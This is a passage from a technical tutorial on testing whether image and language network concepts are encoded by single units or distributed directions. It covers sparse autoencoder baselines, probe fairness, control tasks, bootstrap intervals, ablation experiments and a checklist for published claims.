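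Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. For each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, they picked features by difference in means and fitted a linear probe to them. Guessing would score 0.50.

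| Autoencoder | Layer 12, one feature | Layer 12, five features | Layer 19, one feature | Layer 19, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

The main comparison is between scores of 0.69 and 0.72 for one feature in layer 12. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a dictionary's size alone can inflate such scores, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

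That is a fair warning, but the 0.69 comes from a dictionary with a frozen decoder, whose encoder still trains and determines when a feature is active, so its features are not random. The frozen encoder is closer to a set of random directions. It scored 0.64, which is about 14 of the trained dictionary's 22 points above guessing. In layer 19, the frozen decoder fell further behind the trained dictionary with one feature, by 0.076 instead of 0.029. Across all the dictionaries and models tested, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 one-feature comparisons, so "matches" overstates the baselines' performance.

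A larger pool raises the best single feature's score in two ways. With a limited sample, more features can score well by luck, an advantage that disappears on new data. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a direction close to the concept, which helps on new data too. In the constructed layer above, the best of 256 rotated units was 61% accurate, while the best of 10,000 random directions would reach about 65%, even with unlimited images. Gemma's layer has 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary of 73,728 features offers 32 times as many candidates as a rotated basis would. For a fair comparison, the random baseline needs as many candidates as the dictionary has. A rotated basis already meets this condition when the comparison is with units, because it has as many axes as the layer has units.

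For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders only by eye, on four layers of the image network CLIP. They looked at photographs that activated rarely active features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Units against learned directions in vision networks

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, included an untrained baseline. They studied 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. To find other directions without concept labels, they grouped similar activation patterns with k-means clustering and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each unit or direction by how similar its five most strongly activating images were, using a separate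 measure of visual similarity.

With 256 clusters, the learned directions and the units have the same number of candidates, and the directions scored higher. They also beat the best sparse autoencoder, scoring −0.0159 against its −0.0188 on an arbitrary scale. In a second test, a program had to pick which of two new images would activate a unit or direction more strongly. The directions' advantage was largest when the program compared the images' colours and smallest when it compared their class labels.

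The units also scored lower than the clusters in untrained networks, so training cannot explain the whole difference. Clustering probably favours coherent images by design, because it groups images with similar activations, and even random filters give similar activations to images with similar colours. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that learned directions reveal a trained network's real concepts, although subtracting the untrained difference would make the comparison stronger.

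Klindt and colleagues also summed pairs of units after rescaling them. Most of the 32,640 pairs were less coherent than their better member, but a good fraction were more coherent. Units that were already coherent gained least from a partner. This fits a layer in which some units detect one thing by themselves and others make sense only in combination. The most striking pairs are weaker evidence because they are the best of so many.

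Tests with people also need a baseline. In the 2024 experiment by Colin and colleagues, where mixed directions beat units by 8.9 points in ResNet50, people chose which of two images matched a set of examples, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this baseline for units by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for an image transformer, partly by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

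ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was further above its own floor, so accounting for the floors reversed the earlier ranking. The control did not cover mixed directions, so part of their advantage in 2024 could come from a higher floor.

The 2026 study replaced the two-image choice with tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. In one, people clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image. Among the 377 participants whose answers counted, median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on class labels, where chance was 50. All the features came from sparse autoencoders, because Colin and colleagues consider single neurons too likely to mix several meanings. The study therefore shows that learned directions are much clearer in some networks than in others, but not whether they are clearer than single neurons.

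The choice of measure could also determine which method scores highest. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) scored sparse autoencoders in 27 settings, from three autoencoder designs, three vision networks and three image collections. One measure was the similarity of the images that activate a feature. Another used a language model to guess from captions of image patches what a feature responds to, then to predict the feature's activations elsewhere from that guess. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. It passed a basic check, falling from 0.35 to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions.

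The two measures disagreed. The setting with the highest prediction score, 0.43, had the second-lowest image similarity of all 27, while the setting with the highest image similarity had a prediction score of only 0.16. Chiaburu and colleagues did not score the networks' own units, but a comparison of units with directions would have the same problem. If directions score higher than units on image similarity alone, as in the k-means experiment, units might still score higher on another reasonable measure.

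## A complete comparison, from data split to verdict

Each test rules out one explanation for a combination's higher score, so a researcher has to run several on the same images to reach a verdict on a concept. The researcher also has to order the tests so that early choices don't bias the final scores.

### The claim and the images

The researcher first writes down the claim, including the layer, the concept and the smallest gap that would matter. For example, "In the last convolutional layer, the best combination detects wood at least 5 percentage points more accurately than any single unit." Setting this minimum gap in advance makes it possible to find that a concept is mostly local. Without it, any gap above zero would count as evidence of distributed encoding, and with enough images almost every concept shows such a gap.

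Next, the researcher splits the images into three sets, for fitting, choosing and testing. The fitting set is used to fit weights and thresholds. The choosing set is used to select the best unit, the strength of the weight penalty and which k units to use. Picking the best of 256 units is itself a form of fitting, so the researcher uses the test set only once, for the reported scores. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, likewise require that the images used to evaluate a neuron's label play no part in finding it. Frames from one video, or photographs of one object, belong in the same set.

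Yan and colleagues derived a formula that shows how large the choosing set should be. They considered many candidate concepts for one neuron, but the argument also works for m candidate units and one concept. If the thresholds are already fixed, then with probability 1 − δ every unit's measured accuracy on N images is within

r = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2N )

of its true accuracy. For 256 units, 2,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 4.8 points, so the chosen unit is at most 9.6 points worse than the truly best one. This is a worst-case limit, and the usual loss is much smaller. For IoU, N counts only the examples in which the unit fires or the concept appears. If that is 5% of the 2,000 images, r grows to 21 points.

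### Fitting and scoring

Every unit gets its own weight and bias, fitted on the same images and with the same loss as the combination, so that neither a better threshold nor a free choice of sign can explain the gap between them. The single units and the combination should also use the same pooling. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues gave each activation map a single weight, their ordinary probes became slightly more accurate (84.8% instead of 82.9%), so pooling need not lower the combination's accuracy.

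The single filter and the combination also need to be scored with the same measure, on images with and without the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by removing half of a concept's correct labels, or adding an equal number of wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Accuracy failed because most images neither contain a rare concept nor activate the unit, so wrong labels barely change the score.

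A test set in which half of the images contain the concept largely avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how well a detector would work on ordinary photographs. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of images with the concept and 90% of those without it. If the concept appears in 1% of photographs, about 8% of the images it picks out will contain the concept. The researcher should therefore report precision at the concept's natural frequency as well.

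The same comparison then runs under three other conditions. A control task, from "Control tasks and probe selectivity for image concepts", measures how much the combination gains by recognising recurring kinds of images. The curve over k, from "Limiting the number of filters a probe may use", shows how many units the gain requires. The rotated basis, from "Rotated, untrained and random baselines", shows whether the best unit does better than an arbitrary mixture of units.

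### Removing the context

A combination can pass all of these checks by detecting what usually surrounds an object. To test for this, the researcher can mask the background, replace it, or collect photographs in which the background no longer predicts the concept. Negative images need the same editing, with some other object left visible, so that a grey background does not itself predict the concept.

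The probe that is most accurate on unedited photographs may rely heavily on context. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pooled probes fitted to pixel masks scored 12 points lower than ordinary pooled probes on unedited photographs but 4 points higher on random backgrounds.

Edited photographs look unnatural, which can lower a score even if the probe doesn't use context. The researcher should therefore also refit the unit and the combination on edited training images. If the combination outscores the unit again, the layer holds information about the object itself, and the original probe either relied on an easier clue or was disrupted by the editing. Balanced photographs avoid this problem but are harder to collect.

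### Intervals from resampled images

The last step is to compute an interval for the gap between the two detectors' scores. The researcher draws images from the test set with replacement until the draw is as large as the test set, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then scores both detectors on that draw and records the difference. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses this *paired bootstrap* to compare classifiers. Both detectors are scored on the same draw because a hard set of images lowers both scores but changes their difference much less.

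With a large test set, a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives almost the same interval. If dᵢ is the combination's score on image i minus the unit's, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √( Var(dᵢ) / n )

Suppose a unit is right on 91% of 2,000 images and a combination is right on 93%. If only the combination is right on 4% of the images and only the unit is right on 2%, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 0.55 points and an interval from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the interval to 0.3 to 3.7 points.

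*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred test items. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the measure.

Treating related images as independent also makes an interval too narrow. Miller found that a standard error could triple once the calculation accounted for some questions being about the same text. For images, resampling whole groups of related images addresses this. As a check on its results, *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) resampled 273 video sequences instead of the 681 colonoscopy images they contained.

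To check whether another training sample would have led to a different unit, the researcher can resample the fitting and choosing sets separately and repeat the whole search. Resampling the test set does not show this. Yan and colleagues did something similar for labels, running Network Dissection on 100 resampled sets of images. A unit's most frequent label appeared in an average of 79% of runs for ResNet-50, 91% for an image transformer and only 28% for ConvNeXt. If the best detector of wood is a different unit in different runs, calling one of them "the wood unit" is arbitrary, even if the best score hardly changes.

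### Three invented concepts

The figures below are invented and describe a layer of 256 units. Each concept has 2,000 test images, half of which contain it, and the margin is 5 points.

| | "Striped" | "Airplane" | "Wood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unit | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Combination | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Gap in points (95% interval) | 2 (0.9 to 3.1) | 12 (10.0 to 14.0) | 22 (19.6 to 24.4) |
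| Best rotated unit | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Best 4 units | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Best 32 units | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Control task, unit / combination | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Context removed, unit / combination | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.86 |
| Verdict | Mostly local | Context used by the probe | Good evidence for distribution |

For the control task, the researcher shuffles the "airplane" labels within each scene and the labels for the other two concepts within each object type, so that only the scene or object type still predicts them. To remove context, the researcher masks the backgrounds for "airplane" and balances the objects for the other two concepts, for example by using equal numbers of wooden and metal chairs.

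"Striped" is mostly local. The whole interval for the gap is below the margin, and the best unit scores far higher than the best rotated unit. Adding the other units still reduces errors from 9% to 7%. The best unit may also respond to things that the test images do not include.

Four units are enough for most of the combination's 12-point lead on "airplane", but the lead comes mostly from context, not from a concept distributed over a small group. It shrinks to 3 points when backgrounds are masked, and the combination still leads by 9 points when only the scene predicts the labels. Refitting on masked training images gives 0.78 for the unit and 0.81 for the combination, so the editing did not cause the drop. The remaining 3 points may reflect some distribution, but they are below the margin.

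For "wood", the best unit barely beats the best rotated unit, the score rises slowly with k, and the combination leads by only 3 points on the control task. The gap is still 21 points after the objects are balanced, so memorising object types explains little of it. Spare copies are also an unlikely explanation. Eight units as good as the best one, with independent noise, would reach 0.88, but the best 32 units reach only 0.80. However, some units might detect planks and others wicker, so the researcher should also score the main units on each kind of wood.

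If a researcher repeated this for 1,000 concepts and none had a real gap, about 25 of the 95% intervals would still lie entirely above zero by chance.

### Whether the network uses the information

Even a fair score shows only what a probe can read from a layer. Antverg and Belinkov's second pitfall is that the network may not use that information. They changed the highest-ranked neurons in a multilingual BERT and counted how often the predicted word changed only in the intended way, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept". The Gaussian probe's ranking gave the best predictions from small sets of neurons, but changing those neurons usually had less of the intended effect than changing those ranked by difference in means. For singular and plural in the last layer in Spanish, changing 80 neurons ranked by difference in means changed 40% of words as intended, while changing 140 neurons from the Gaussian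 ranking changed 16%.

How the neurons were changed also mattered. In an early layer, Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of 768 neurons to zero without increasing errors. For Spanish gender, setting the top 50 neurons to zero never changed only the gender, but shifting the same 50 towards the average for the other gender changed only the gender for 37% of words. If setting neurons to zero has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use them.

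Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in an image transformer trained to count black shapes. They copied activations from one image into another to see whether the network's count changed. In the final layers, a probe could decode the count with over 90% accuracy from image patches containing shapes, but copying the activations from those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe decoded the count poorly from such patches, yet copying their activations could change the network's answer. The result does not show how common the mismatch is, because they studied one network with very simple images and tested positions instead of units.

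Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed that removing the direction a probe uses does not test whether the network needs the information, because the information usually survives elsewhere in the layer. Suppose two units both equal 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, and the probe reads only the first. Removing the first unit disables that probe, but a new probe can read the second. The network's performance collapses if it reads only the first unit and stays the same if it reads only the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs the information about dogs, since the second unit still carries it.

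In small sequence models, Jiang found that a probe refitted after removing one direction nearly always recovered its original accuracy. Jiang then removed directions one at a time until a fresh probe performed at chance or 100 directions were gone. On two tasks that require tracking a running state, removing one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. In one run, a fresh probe was near chance after 23 removals and the model still solved the task, which is evidence that it did not need the linearly readable information in that layer. A network could still use information that a linear probe cannot read.

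### What ablation would add to each verdict

*Ablating* a unit means fixing its activation at zero or at its average. The effect may be visible only for certain classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*). Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. These drops are partly luck, since they are the largest among 365 classes. But both classes are scenes with beds, and Zhou and colleagues found that removing random directions did less damage to individual classes.

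For each concept, the researcher should separately ablate the best unit, a random unit with a similar average and variance, a small set of units, and random sets of the same size. Refitting the probe after each ablation shows how much information is left.

For "striped", suppose that ablating the best unit makes the network miss many zebras, and ablating the matched unit does not. The network then uses the best unit, which strengthens the case for calling it a striped unit. Suppose instead that the network recognises zebras as well as before. If the refitted probe's score falls from 0.93 to about 0.65, that would mean the network does not need most of the stripe information to recognise zebras. If the probe still scores 0.90 instead, other units carry copies of the information, and the network may be using those.

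For "airplane", the researcher should ablate the sky units separately from the airplane unit. If this lowers accuracy on airplanes more than ablating matched random units does, the network also uses the sky. If it doesn't, the sky information may be used only by the probe, although the researcher should refit the probe to confirm that the ablation removed that information.

For "wood", ablating one unit should do little, while ablating the top 32 should hurt the recognition of wooden objects more than ablating 32 random units. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five most important units for a scene class lowered its accuracy by an average of 28 points, and removing ten by more than 40. Removing random sets of units had almost no effect. If ablating five units hurts the recognition of wooden objects as much as ablating 32, the network relies on a few units, even though a probe can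 read the concept from many.

A probe refitted after the top 32 units are removed may still detect wood well. If the network is unaffected, the researcher has to keep removing directions, as Jiang did. The random comparison becomes essential at that stage, because some of Jiang's models lost more than half of their accuracy above chance on one task when 100 random directions were removed from a layer of 128.

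### Checklist for a published claim

- Do the scores come from images that played no part in fitting weights and thresholds or choosing units?
- Does every unit have its own fitted threshold and sign, and did the researchers pick the best unit by its own score?
- Do the test images include many without the concept, including look-alikes?
- Does the paper give an interval for the gap itself and say how large a gap would matter?
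- Does the control task use random labels that recur across images of the same kind? One random label per photograph is not enough.
- How many units does it take to come close to the full combination, and does the best unit beat the best rotated one?
- Does the gap remain when the background no longer predicts the concept?
- If the paper claims that the network uses the information, did the researchers change the activations, compare the effect with random changes of the same size, and refit a probe afterwards?
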